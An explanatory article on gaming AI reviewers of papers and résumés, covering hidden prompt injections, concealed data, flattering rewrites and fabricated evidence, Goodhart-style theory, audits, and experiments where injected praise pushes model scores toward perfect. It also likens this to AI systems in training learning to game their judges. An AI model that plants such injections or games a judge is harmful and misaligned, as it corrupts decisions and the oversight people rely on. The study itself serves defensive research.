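# Submissions optimized to pass AI reviewers, and what they mean for scalable oversight

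## How AI reviewers read documents and what submitters can change

An AI reviewer is a language model, a program of the kind behind ChatGPT, that reads a submitted document and returns a score, a ranking or a written assessment. Academic conferences use AI reviewers on research papers, employers use them on résumés, and some research funders use them to sort grant proposals before people read them. Each case has a submitter, who gains from a favourable judgement, and an overseer, the institution or person who relies on the model's output to make a decision. Submitters have always written with their readers in mind, but now they can often run the AI reviewer, or similar software, on their own document before submitting it.

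Institutions turn to AI reviewers mostly because of the volume of submissions. The AAAI conference, a large annual AI research meeting, received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, up from about 15,000 the year before (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). It needed over 28,000 committee members to handle them. Most referees are unpaid and many are early in their careers (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). Publishers and conference chairs have argued that AI would make reviewing more consistent as well as faster. AI reviews are also cheap, costing less than a dollar each at AAAI.

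Many referees already use AI without waiting for permission. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, cite figures for ICLR 2026, another large AI conference, from Pangram, which makes AI-text detectors. Pangram estimated that AI wrote 21% of the reviews outright and that only 43% were entirely human work. Such detectors make mistakes, so the figures are rough, but an author may well face an AI reviewer at a venue that never officially adopted one.

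### From file to score

A submission is usually a PDF, which stores characters with their positions, sizes and colours. The overseer's software extracts the text, or reads it from an image of the page, and puts it in a prompt with the operator's instructions on what to look for, what scale to use and what form the answer should take. The model processes the prompt as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and generates its answer, including any score, one token at a time. Generation usually involves some randomness, so the same paper can get a 5 on one run and a 6 on the next.

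Deployed systems build on this in different ways. The AAAI system gave the model a plain-text version of each paper alongside the PDF, because the model misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF. Five stages examined the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, using a code interpreter and web search where useful. Further stages drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Many hiring systems instead break a résumé into fields and score the fields, as *ResumeShield* (2026) notes.

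Text extraction can discard the evidence that a passage was hidden. White text on a white background is invisible to a person, but once software has extracted the characters, it looks like any other text. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) points out that, in document systems generally, the original file may show why a passage shouldn't be trusted, but the flattened prompt no longer does.

The other, more basic problem is that a language model receives instructions and data in one stream. A database can receive commands and data through separate channels, so that data never runs as a command. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in a document to divert a model from the task its operator set. *Defending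 Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives the example of a job application. The employer's prompt asks for a candidate's strengths and weaknesses, but the CV includes an instruction to disregard that request and name this candidate as the best fit. The model may obey the CV because developers train models to follow instructions. Further training can make this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

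### Merit and score

Not all tuning involves commands, so it helps to have a more general description. Li and colleagues give one. Let x be a document. Its merit V(x) is the value that a consensus of careful experts would assign to it, and f(x) is the score from the AI reviewer, which the overseer uses as an approximation of V. The submitter looks for a version x′ that solves

maximise f(x′), subject to |V(x′) − V(x)| ≤ ε.

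The tolerance ε is there because human reviewers disagree with each other, so small differences in merit mean little. Li and colleagues add a fluency condition that x′ must pass for ordinary scientific writing, which they express as a limit on how improbable the text may be under a language model. Holding V steady matters because people still read many of these papers after the AI does, and a version that scores well with the AI but annoys the experts may gain nothing.

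In a hypothetical example, a conference sends a paper on to human referees if its AI score is at least 6, and ε is 0.3.

| Version of the paper | V | f |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Abstract reworded | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Abstract and introduction reframed | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| Claims exaggerated | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| New control experiment added | 6.1 | 6.2 |

The submitter picks the reframed version, which clears the bar by raising the score 1.1 points while changing merit by only 0.1. The exaggerated version scores even higher, but its merit drops by 0.8, which is outside the tolerance, and a human referee would probably object later. The new experiment also clears the bar, and does so honestly because it raises merit along with the score. But it might take three months, while the reframing takes an afternoon. An untuned rival paper with V = 5.8 and f = 5.8 stays below the bar.

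An AI reviewer can be badly wrong about V without being easy to exploit in this way. In a study led by Verma, six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. Four accepted nearly all the papers, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. The conference had accepted under a quarter. If a reviewer overrates every document equally, the overseer can raise the acceptance threshold and keep the ranking. But tuning raises the scores of only the tuned documents, and changing the threshold can't undo that.

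AI reviewers' scores vary randomly, so a submitter who tries twenty versions and keeps the highest-scoring one has partly selected for luck. An experimenter needs to score that version again before attributing the gain to the rewrite.

### Four kinds of tuning

The kinds differ in what changes in the document and in who could notice.

Hidden instructions are commands to the AI reviewer that human readers cannot see. They are the simplest form of prompt injection, and Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports them in published papers. They don't change the science in the paper, so V stays the same, and f changes only if the model follows them.

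Hidden data is concealed content that gives no command but that the model reads as part of the document. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found hidden skill lists and copied job requirements in real résumés. A filter that looks for suspicious commands will miss a hidden list of programming languages, because the list is normal résumé content and only its placement is deceptive.

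Presentation-only rewriting changes a submission's visible wording and framing but not its methods, evidence or results. A rule against it is hard to write because much of it is indistinguishable from good editing, and some of it is good editing. If the new wording helps experts understand the work, part of the higher score is deserved.

Invented evidence is false content, such as a qualification the applicant does not hold or an experiment nobody ran. It can be in visible or hidden text, so it can overlap with hidden data. *ResumeShield* cites field measurements suggesting that fabricated qualifications can work more reliably than hidden instructions, because a system that sorts a résumé into fields before scoring it may drop a stray instruction but will keep a qualification.

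Invented evidence also complicates the definition of V. Experts usually take a paper's reported data on trust, so a fabricated result could raise their opinion of the paper as well as the model's. For this kind of tuning, merit has to mean what experts would conclude if they knew what had actually been done. Exaggerated claims fall between rewriting and invention, because the data are real but the description of them is not quite true.

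### Access to the judge

How well a submitter can optimize a document depends on how much they can learn about the reviewer. A submitter with no access relies on general beliefs about what language models reward and never sees a score. Someone with a similar model can do better by writing a plausible reviewing prompt, tuning the document against that stand-in, and hoping the gain carries over to the real reviewer. Researchers call this carryover transfer. A submitter who can query the real reviewer repeatedly doesn't have to guess, because they see its verdict on each version. A submitter who has the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, can run unlimited trials in private. They can also calculate which changes of wording would raise the score, instead of finding them by trial and error.

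Authors submitting to AAAI were in roughly the same position as someone with a model similar to the reviewer. Biswas and colleagues name the model, OpenAI's GPT-5, which anyone could pay to use, and describe each stage of the system. They withhold the exact prompts to reduce the risk of "prompt-targeted optimization". Authors got one AI review, after submitting, and it contained no score. Leaving out the score probably protects the system less than it seems to, since a submitter can get one from a similar model.

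Some venues are giving authors more access to AI feedback, for good reasons. ICML, another large AI conference, offered it before its 2026 deadline so that authors could improve their papers. If the same model later judged the submissions, authors could use such feedback to test their papers on it in advance.

### How good the reviewers are on ordinary documents

This matters because AI reviewers are good enough to rely on. In the AAAI-26 deployment, the system produced one clearly labelled AI review for each of the 22,977 main-track papers that went to full review, all in under a day. The AI reviews did not replace any human referees or make recommendations. Senior committee members saw each one alongside at least two human reviews when they decided which papers should advance.

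The organisers then surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 voluntary responses. Respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest gap was in identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents also thought the AI reviews overemphasised minor issues more than the human ones did. Among committee respondents, 13.8% agreed that the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper.

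Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 errors that a language model had planted in published papers. It caught 64%, compared with 43% for a single simple prompt. The errors were not designed to get past the reviewer, and the papers were not optimised to get a favourable review from it. Some survey respondents worried that authors would optimise papers for AI preferences at the expense of the science.

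*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) makes the strongest claim for AI reviewing so far. The study used 124 manuscripts and their 134 human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before journal submission. Of the authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their reviews high or very high in quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice, once with the human reviewers' guidelines and no tools, and once with a purpose-built prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, from a different company, then compared the AI and human reviews overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods and framing. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) explains that GPT-5.5 compared each pair in both orders, and a review won only if it won both times.

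With the web-enabled reviews, the AI won 132 of the 134 pairs. In the other two, reversing the order of the reviews changed the verdict. Three former journal editors judged ten pairs each without knowing which reviews were human, and chose the AI review 26 times out of 30. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) adds that, in an error audit of the reviews written without tools, AI claims were judged incorrect in 57 of 1,039 assessments (about 5%), compared with 152 of 956 (about 16%) for the human reviews.

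*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects objections from several readers: the papers were almost all quantitative, a language model generated the dimensions of comparison, and the editors may not have known the papers' fields. The last objection has some force because the editors had not read the manuscripts either. But the error audit depends less on anyone's taste in reviews, and it supports the same conclusion as the editors' judgments.

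The study did not test manipulation. Authors sent rapidPeer their drafts to get advice from a human, with no acceptance at stake, so they had no reason to tune them for a model. Many of the human reviews also predate ChatGPT. The study compared the quality of written advice, whereas submitters care about the verdict. In the notation above, King and Worthington measured how well an AI reviewer does on x. A tuned document is an x′ that someone selected because the reviewer scores it highly, and a reviewer that does well on x may not do well on x′.

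The gap would matter under one of their policy ideas, which Turner (2026) describes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*. Journals could require authors to submit an AI review generated with the journal's official prompt, along with a letter about any remaining disagreements. Authors could then revise against that prompt as often as they liked. The editor would also have a second AI review from a private prompt, which would help only to the extent that gains against the public prompt don't transfer to the private one.

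### Scalable oversight

AI developers face a similar problem with their own systems. Scalable oversight refers to methods by which people, usually with AI help, supervise AI work that is too large or difficult for them to check directly. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the aim as letting a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. The proposals it lists include debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, and self-critique, in which a model points out flaws in its own output. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) stresses that developers need an accurate reward signal for training, even on tasks too complex for people to verify. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier lab using such protocols in production. Journals and employers, however, already use AI to judge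 submissions from people with a strong interest in the verdict.

An AI system in training is in the same position as the author or job applicant. A judge scores its answers, and over very many rounds, training shifts the system towards whatever scored well. An author has to make an extra effort to practise against an AI reviewer, but a model trained on a judge's scores gets that practice through training itself. The question in both settings is what happens to the judgement when those being judged can practise against the judge.

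## Theory: what happens to a score when submitters respond to it

Economists and computer scientists studied how people respond to scoring rules long before anyone used a language model as a judge. The best-known idea is Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, warned that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The more familiar version came later, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Taken literally, this would mean that no exam or job interview is a good measure, so later writers have tried to work out when a measure fails and how badly.

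### How a measure fails

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms. The simplest, regressional Goodhart, occurs even without gaming. If a score is merit plus noise, the documents with the highest scores tend to have had good luck as well as high merit. If merit and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, a paper that scores 2 points above average has an expected merit only 1 point above average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest form to beat, because a selector who knows how noisy the score is can discount it. Discounting corrects the estimate of merit but doesn't recover the information lost to noise.

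Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high score leads to cases unlike those used to check the measure. An example is when an AI reviewer tested on ordinary manuscripts is used on one tuned to pass it.

Causal Goodhart occurs when people raise a measure without changing what made it informative. Careful authors may tend to write long discussions of their papers' limitations, but adding one to a careless paper doesn't make the experiment more careful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI models trained too heavily to score well with a learned judge, gives a similar example involving the length of answers.

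In adversarial Goodhart, someone whose goals differ from the overseer's deliberately exploits one or more of these weaknesses, as a submitter does when tuning a document for an AI reviewer.

The damage depends on how large the measure's errors can get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where pushing the measure further doesn't help the real goal, from a strong form, where it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap between goal and measure, meaning how often very large errors occur. If an AI reviewer overrates papers by at most half a point, the top-scoring papers will still be good. But if a hidden instruction can get a hopeless paper full marks, the top of the ranking may be mostly papers scored in error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this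 classification without assuming that the errors are independent of the goal.

### Signals that used to be costly

In Michael Spence's 1973 model of signalling, a signal can stay informative even when candidates are trying to impress, if it is harder for weak candidates to send than for strong ones. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) gives the exact condition: the marginal cost of a higher signal must fall as the candidate's quality rises. An equilibrium then exists in which the overseer can infer each candidate's quality from the signal.

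Suppose a job is worth 10 units of effort to every applicant, and the employer asks for a detailed written work sample. Producing a good one takes a strong applicant 6 units and a weak applicant 12. Only the strong applicants send one, so the employer can identify them. If a language model cuts the effort to 1 unit for everyone, all the applicants send a good sample and the employer learns nothing from it.

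The employer could ask for something more demanding. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) shows that this can work when the signal has no upper limit, because the employer can set the bar just above the level weak candidates find worth reaching, and strong candidates, who start higher, can still reach it. It fails when the signal has a ceiling that anyone can reach with little effort. Polished prose probably has such a ceiling, while a record of experiments that others have repeated probably doesn't.

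### A game between overseer and submitters

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the problem as a game that computer scientists can analyse. Its opening example is a school that finds a strong correlation between pupils' success and the number of books in their homes. If the school uses this for admissions, parents can buy books that nobody reads to improve their children's chances.

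The game has two moves. First the overseer, whom Hardt and colleagues call the Jury, publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting inputs. Then the submitter, the Contestant, sees the rule and may change the input at some cost. The Jury wants its decisions to match the true quality of the original input. The Contestant gets +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, minus the cost of any change. If the rule already accepts the original input, the Contestant's best response is to leave it unchanged. Otherwise, the Contestant finds the acceptable input with the lowest cost of change and submits it if that cost is below 2, the difference between the payoffs for acceptance and rejection.

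An overseer who can predict this response can correct for it. Suppose a conference wants papers whose honest score is at least 6, and authors find it worthwhile to game their scores by up to one point. If the conference sets the bar at 7, papers with an honest score of 6 or above get in and weaker ones don't. But every author with an honest score between 6 and 7 then has to game to get in, even though their paper already met the conference's standard.

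The correction is feasible when costs are what Hardt and colleagues call separable, meaning that the cost of a move depends on the difference between a value assigned to the new position and a value assigned to the old one, as with the price of 50 extra books. For such costs, they give an efficient algorithm that learns a nearly optimal rule from labelled examples. On spam from a Brazilian social network, their approach beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the spammers' costs were a rough guess.

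For general cost functions, though, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a similar assumption, even finding a local optimum, a rule that no small change would improve, takes more than polynomial time. Both results concern the worst case, and a particular conference or employer may face an easier problem.

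Two of the game's assumptions fit language models badly. Hardt and colleagues assume that the Contestant knows the rule exactly, but a job applicant usually doesn't. They also assume that the Contestant makes a change only if it will succeed and is worth the effort. But when a rewrite takes one prompt, people may as well do it whether or not they need it.

### Equal and unequal gains

The bar in the conference example could only work because every author could game by the same amount. Let

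score = merit + noise + gaming gain,

with the three parts independent, and merit and noise each of variance 1. If everyone gains the same amount, the gain has no variance. The score then has variance 2, and its correlation with merit is 1/√2, or 0.71, exactly as it would be without gaming. If the gain also has variance 1, the score has variance 3 and the correlation drops to 1/√3, or 0.58.

Equal gains, like equal overrating, leave the ranking alone. The same people win, and the submitters have only wasted their effort. No one can safely stop, because whoever stops alone falls behind. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, found the matching pattern in experiments, with gains in rank falling towards zero as more applicants manipulated. (On a scale with a maximum, even equal gains can do harm, by pushing many good papers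 to the same top mark.)

Unequal gains from tuning act like extra noise in the score. If all the parts of the score are normally distributed and the overseer accepts the top 10%, the average merit of the accepted group is 1.24 standard deviations above the mean with equal gains and 1.01 with unequal ones, because some places go to people who are better at tuning.

The independence assumption matters a lot. In the last two rows of this table, the gain still has variance 1, but its correlation with merit is 0.5 or −0.5.

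| Gaming gain | Correlation of score with merit |
| --- | --- |
| None, or equal for everyone | 0.71 |
| Unequal, unrelated to merit | 0.58 |
| Unequal, larger for better submitters | 0.75 |
| Unequal, larger for weaker submitters | 0.35 |

If better submitters are also better at gaming, the score can be more informative than it was without gaming. In this example, that happens once the correlation between merit and gain passes about 0.37. The bottom row is more worrying for AI review, since a weak paper has more room to gain from a flattering rewrite than an excellent one.

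*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) gives a general model of how people respond to being judged. People differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can go beyond it. An observer sees only the action they take, which reflects both. As the stakes rise, or as manipulation gets easier, that action reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. A language model that makes manipulation easier should therefore make scores less informative about merit, unless it also evens out people's gaming ability.

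In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, the same two economists study how much weight the overseer should put on the score. In their model, submitters game the score more when the overseer gives it a larger weight, β. Suppose merit and gaming ability are independent with variance 1, there is no noise, and the observed score is merit plus β times gaming ability. The overseer's mean squared error in estimating merit is then (1 − β)² + β⁴. An overseer who fits the rule to data from before anyone gamed will choose β = 1 and get an error of 1, which is no better than ignoring the score. Refitting after each round of gaming eventually settles at β = 0.68, with an error of 0.32. But the best choice is β = 0.59, with an error of 0.29. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 adds almost no error directly, and it discourages gaming, which makes the score a better measure of merit.

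This is hard to stick to because, once the scores are in, the overseer could predict merit better by giving them more weight. Submitters who expect that will game the scores more. Frankel and Kartik add that a bank or college in a competitive market may be unable to give scores less weight, because its rivals will use the information.

Some evidence counts against the gloomier reading. *Stakes and Signals*, a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, compares similar Brazilian students who took the same standardised test either as a low-stakes school assessment or as an entrance exam for top universities. The gap between richer and poorer students was wider when the stakes were high, which fits the idea that wealthier families pay for test preparation. Yet the high-stakes scores predicted college outcomes better. One possible explanation is that, as in the third row of the table,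 the students who gained most were also those who would do well later. Some of the preparation may also have taught them something useful.

### Rewarding real improvement

Most of these models treat any response to the rule as gaming and leave out real improvement. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a rule can get people to put their effort into improving.

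In their classroom example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. An hour of studying adds 2 units to each. An hour spent preparing to cheat on the test adds 3 units to the test alone, and an hour spent copying homework answers adds 3 to the homework alone. Cheating therefore raises either mark faster than studying does. But if marks rise in proportion to effort and the teacher weights the two equally, studying adds 2 points an hour to the final grade and either form of cheating adds only 1.5, so a student who wants the best grade will study.

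The general criterion is whether a student can get the same scores in less time by cheating instead of studying. Replacing one hour of study takes 2/3 of an hour of cheating on the test and 2/3 of an hour of copying, so cheating takes longer. If cheating on the test and copying each added 5 units an hour instead of 3, the replacement would take only 0.8 hours, and no rule that gives higher marks for higher scores could get the student to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this criterion holds in general, and that whenever any such rule can produce the desired effort, a simple weighted sum can too. An overseer who knows how effort turns into scores therefore gains nothing here from a more complicated formula.

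Separate criteria would help an AI reviewer if a new experiment raised the marks for soundness, significance and evidence, while a rewrite raised only the mark for clarity. But if one model produces all the marks, a flattering rewrite may raise every one of them, and the extra criteria add little. In the hypothetical conference of the previous section, reframing a paper took an afternoon and raised its score more than a control experiment that took three months. When reframing gains that much more for so much less time, changing the weights on the criteria can't help. The overseer needs some feature that the experiment improves and a rewrite can't, such as data and code that someone runs.

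### Audits and penalties

An overseer can also check some submissions and punish the cheating it finds. Let gaming be worth G to the submitter. The overseer audits a share p of submissions, and an audit detects gaming with probability d. A submitter whom the audit catches loses G and also pays a penalty F. Gaming then doesn't pay if

G < p·d·(F + G).

With G = 1, p = 0.1 and d = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.09 × (F + 1), so F must exceed about 10, which means the penalty must be about ten times what the submitter hoped to gain. Auditing half of all submissions (p = 0.5) would lower the minimum F to about 1.2. If audits catch only one case in five (d = 0.2) at the original 10% audit rate, F must exceed 49.

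Ebrahimi and Franceschetti have essentially the same condition, except that they measure the gain from gaming relative to the submitter's best honest option. In one of their examples, earning a credential reduces an applicant's payoff by 0.6 and faking a report of assets reduces it by 0.2, so faking leaves the applicant 0.4 better off. Getting caught would reduce the payoff by 2, counting the lost acceptance. At a 5% chance of detection, the expected loss is 0.1, so the applicant fakes. At 40%, it is 0.8, so the applicant earns the credential. If no honest option is worthwhile, an audit drives the applicant away.

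Severe penalties require fewer resources than audits, but some will fall on innocent people. Suppose a conference audits 10% of 10,000 honest submissions, wrongly flags 2% of the audited ones, and sets the penalty at ten times the value of acceptance. Twenty honest authors would face that penalty. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, an overseer who doesn't bear the harm of false accusations chooses the harshest penalty allowed and very little detection. An overseer who weighed everyone's interests would audit more and punish less. Neither overseer should keep auditing once the gaming has stopped, because further audits can only lead to penalties for innocent people.

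Submitters also differ in how much they have to lose. A professor with a public record may fear a misconduct finding, while an applicant sending out 300 résumés loses little if one employer bans them. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that when the overseer audits everyone at the same rate, it is often best to deter submitters with more to lose and tolerate some gaming by the rest. A submitter with several ways to game the score will switch to another if only one becomes risky, so the overseer has to cover every profitable method.

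None of this applies to tuning that breaks no rule. If F is zero, the condition becomes G < p·d·G, which is impossible because p·d can't exceed 1. Audits and penalties can work against hidden instructions, hidden data and invented evidence, but not against presentation-only rewriting unless the overseer can find a workable way to ban it.

### Two tickets

If the overseer can't stop people from rewriting, it could try to make the gains more equal. *Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues, ICML 2025) proposes a way to do this for hiring. The applicant submits a résumé, possibly written by a language model. The employer then rewrites it with its own language model, scores both versions, and keeps the higher score, so each applicant has two chances to pass.

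They started by testing 50 qualified and 50 unqualified résumés. For one job, rewriting by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the unqualified résumés scores similar to those of unedited qualified ones. Cheaper models helped much less, so applicants with better models had an advantage. A second rewrite by the same model changed little, which suggested that the employer's rewrite would most help applicants who hadn't already had a good one.

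Suppose a résumé falls below the employer's threshold as written, but passes with probability 0.6 if a premium model rewrites it, 0.2 if a free model does, and 0.5 if the employer's model does. Under ordinary hiring, the gap in acceptance rates between a premium user and a free user is 0.4. With the second ticket, which adds the employer's rewrite, an applicant fails only if both rewrites fail. That probability is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for the premium user and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for the free user. Their acceptance rates rise to 0.8 and 0.6, which halves the gap to 0.2.

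Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the scheme never widens the gap for any résumé. It also never lowers the share of qualified applicants who get through, in either group. The assumptions are fairly demanding:

- A rewrite replaces style completely and leaves real qualifications untouched, so nobody invents anything.
- The two groups of applicants are equally qualified, and one group's model is reliably better than the other's.
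- Rewriting is free, and applicants can tell which of their versions will score higher.
- The employer wants no unqualified hires at all and, subject to that, as many qualified ones as possible.
- The best threshold is the same with and without the second ticket. A sufficient condition is that the employer's model is no better than the best one applicants have.

Repeating the employer's step many times makes the outcome independent of which model the applicant used. But this requires the employer's model to be at least as good as the applicants' best model. The condition that keeps the threshold safe is that the employer's model is no better than the applicants' best, since with a stronger model the employer might itself raise unqualified applicants above the threshold. Both conditions hold only if the two models are equally good.

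The scheme did fairly well in a test on 520 real résumés from designers and project managers. When half the applicants had GPT-4o and the other half had no language model, the second ticket raised the share of qualified applicants accepted for the design job from 22% to 38%, and cut the gap between the groups from 27 percentage points to 1. For the project-management job, the share rose only from 11% to 14%, and the gap fell from 10 points to 5. When the other half had GPT-4o mini, there was almost no gap to begin with. The scoring program compared words in the résumé with words in the job description, so the test doesn't show how the scheme would do with a language model as the judge. The scheme also doesn't protect against fabricated qualifications, because the employer's model would preserve them.

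### Keeping the criteria secret

The obvious alternative is to tell submitters less about the rule, since they can't calculate the best response to a rule they don't know. Hardt and colleagues accept that secrecy may be necessary in some cases. Withholding a prompt also takes no effort, and the AAAI organisers withheld theirs.

But Hardt and colleagues don't consider secrecy "a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from past decisions. In some fields the law requires openness anyway. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders, and a secret rule can't steer anyone towards useful effort.

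The insider problem can be severe. In the correlation example, suppose one submitter in ten learns the secret criteria and gains 3 points, while the others gain nothing. The gain has a variance of 0.81, and the correlation of score with merit falls from 0.71 to 0.60. If the overseer published the criteria and everyone gained the 3 points, the correlation would return to 0.71. In practice it would be a little lower, because submitters with better models or more time would gain more. Perfect secrecy would also give 0.71, with no wasted effort, so the case for publishing depends on how likely a leak is.

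Language models weaken the case for secrecy in another way. Applicants in Cohen and colleagues' experiments did not need to know the scoring rule, because a general request to improve the résumé, with no mention of the job, raised many scores. If most AI reviewers give higher scores to the same kind of prose, hiding the exact prompt protects only against more precise tuning.

Hiding the audit rate is probably a worse idea than hiding the criteria, because submitters respond to the rate they believe in. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti point out that if submitters underestimate the rate, the overseer spends resources on audits that don't deter. An overseer might reasonably publish its general criteria and audit policy and keep only the exact prompt private.

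### Predictions to test

These models disagree in places, and several of their predictions can be checked against data:

- Average gains from tuning should say little about the damage to selection. The spread of the gains should matter more, along with whether weak submissions gain most. An experiment that reports only a mean improvement can't settle this.
- If tuning is costly, it should be most common among submissions just below the bar. If it is nearly free, it should appear everywhere, including in documents that would have passed without it.
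- As good writing gets cheaper, polish should become a worse predictor of merit. Features that remain expensive to fake should hold up better.
- Raising the stakes should make scores less informative if gaming ability is unrelated to merit or goes with low merit. If it goes with high merit, scores could improve, as they did in Brazil.
- Audits with real penalties should reduce hidden instructions and fabrication, but some of those submitters should switch to visible rewriting.
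- Secrecy should help only where gains fail to transfer from a stand-in model to the real reviewer.

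## Experiments: hidden instructions and inserted praise

The most direct way to test whether submitters can manipulate an AI reviewer is to give it the same document twice, once as written and once with a few sentences added in the submitter's favour. The document's merit stays the same, so any consistent change in the score comes from the added text. Researchers have run this test on thousands of conference papers and on synthetic résumés. The effects range from no change to a perfect score, depending on the model, the wording, and how high the model's scores were without the added text.

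### Generous baselines

For *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) drew 1,000 papers at random from the ICLR 2024 submissions and had ten models review them under three conditions. The papers had either no added text, a sentence that called the paper really good and asked for high scores, or a sentence that did the opposite. Keuper told the models in the reviewing prompt that ICLR accepts under a quarter of papers. He counted a rating of "borderline accept" or better as an acceptance, and by that standard human reviewers accepted 43%.

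| Model | No added text | Praise added | Criticism added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 94% | 99% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Several of these models accepted nearly everything even without inserted praise, so reaching 100% with it was a small change. (Keuper's abstract gives a rate over 95% for many models, but in the detailed results two are above 95% and two more are at 94%.) Mistral Medium could have risen by only one point even if the praise had controlled it completely, so its result can't distinguish a strong effect from a weak one. The results for GPT-5-mini, which started at 54%, and for inserted criticism are much more informative. No author would insert criticism of their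 own paper, but the models with high starting rates had plenty of room to fall, and five of them fell to zero.

Qwen3 32B and the two models at the bottom of the table hardly changed their ratings in either direction. This may not mean they are robust, because they also gave invalid ratings in 56% to 70% of their reviews, most often a 4, which isn't on ICLR's scale. They may have ignored the added sentence for the same reason they ignored the rating format.

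Keuper's set-up probably made manipulation easier than it would be in practice. The added sentence came at the start of the user's message, before the extracted paper, where a model could reasonably treat it as part of the reviewer's request.

### Wording and optimization

An effect is easier to see in average scores than in acceptance rates. In *Give a Positive Review Only*, a NeurIPS workshop study, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hid text in 100 ICLR 2025 submissions and had five models rate each one three times on a scale of 1 to 10. They began with four fixed texts that other authors had put in real manuscripts: a blunt command, an appeal to the model's role, a combination of the two, and a long outline posing as reviewing guidelines. They then optimized the hidden text by having a language model read the resulting review and rewrite the text to get a higher score, for up to three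 rounds.

| Reviewer | No added text | Best fixed text | Optimized text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 7.06 | 9.86 | 10.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.03 | 8.94 | 9.84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.07 | 9.61 | 9.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.38 | 7.84 | 8.83 |
| GPT-5 | 5.73 | 6.97 | 6.99 |

The ratings in the optimized column are somewhat inflated, because Zhou and colleagues recorded the highest rating across the rounds and didn't score the winning text again. Luck can't explain an average of 10.00, but it could explain part of GPT-5's gain. Optimization also raised GPT-5's ratings no more than the best fixed text did. The optimization had started from the blunt command and the combination, neither of which had much effect on GPT-5.

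GPT-5's responses to the fixed texts suggest why. The blunt command added 0.05 points, the appeal to its role 0.82, and the fake guidelines 1.24. Combining the command with the appeal added only 0.20, so the command seems to have weakened the appeal. With DeepSeek, the combination was the strongest of the four. Zhou and colleagues think GPT-5 learned in training to recognise overt attempts to override its instructions, but not text that resembles legitimate guidance.

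*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found something similar with the smaller GPT-5-mini on 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. An overt general command raised the average rating by only 0.35, from 6.86 to 7.21. Text aimed at one field of the review had a much larger effect. Requests for a perfect score and requests to list a single weakness each worked in 30% of cases. GPT-5-mini had never given a 10 without such a request, so its 30% rate of perfect scores is easier to interpret than Keuper's 100%. The older GPT-4o-mini was easier to manipulate, giving a perfect score in 57% of cases and listing a single weakness in 81%.

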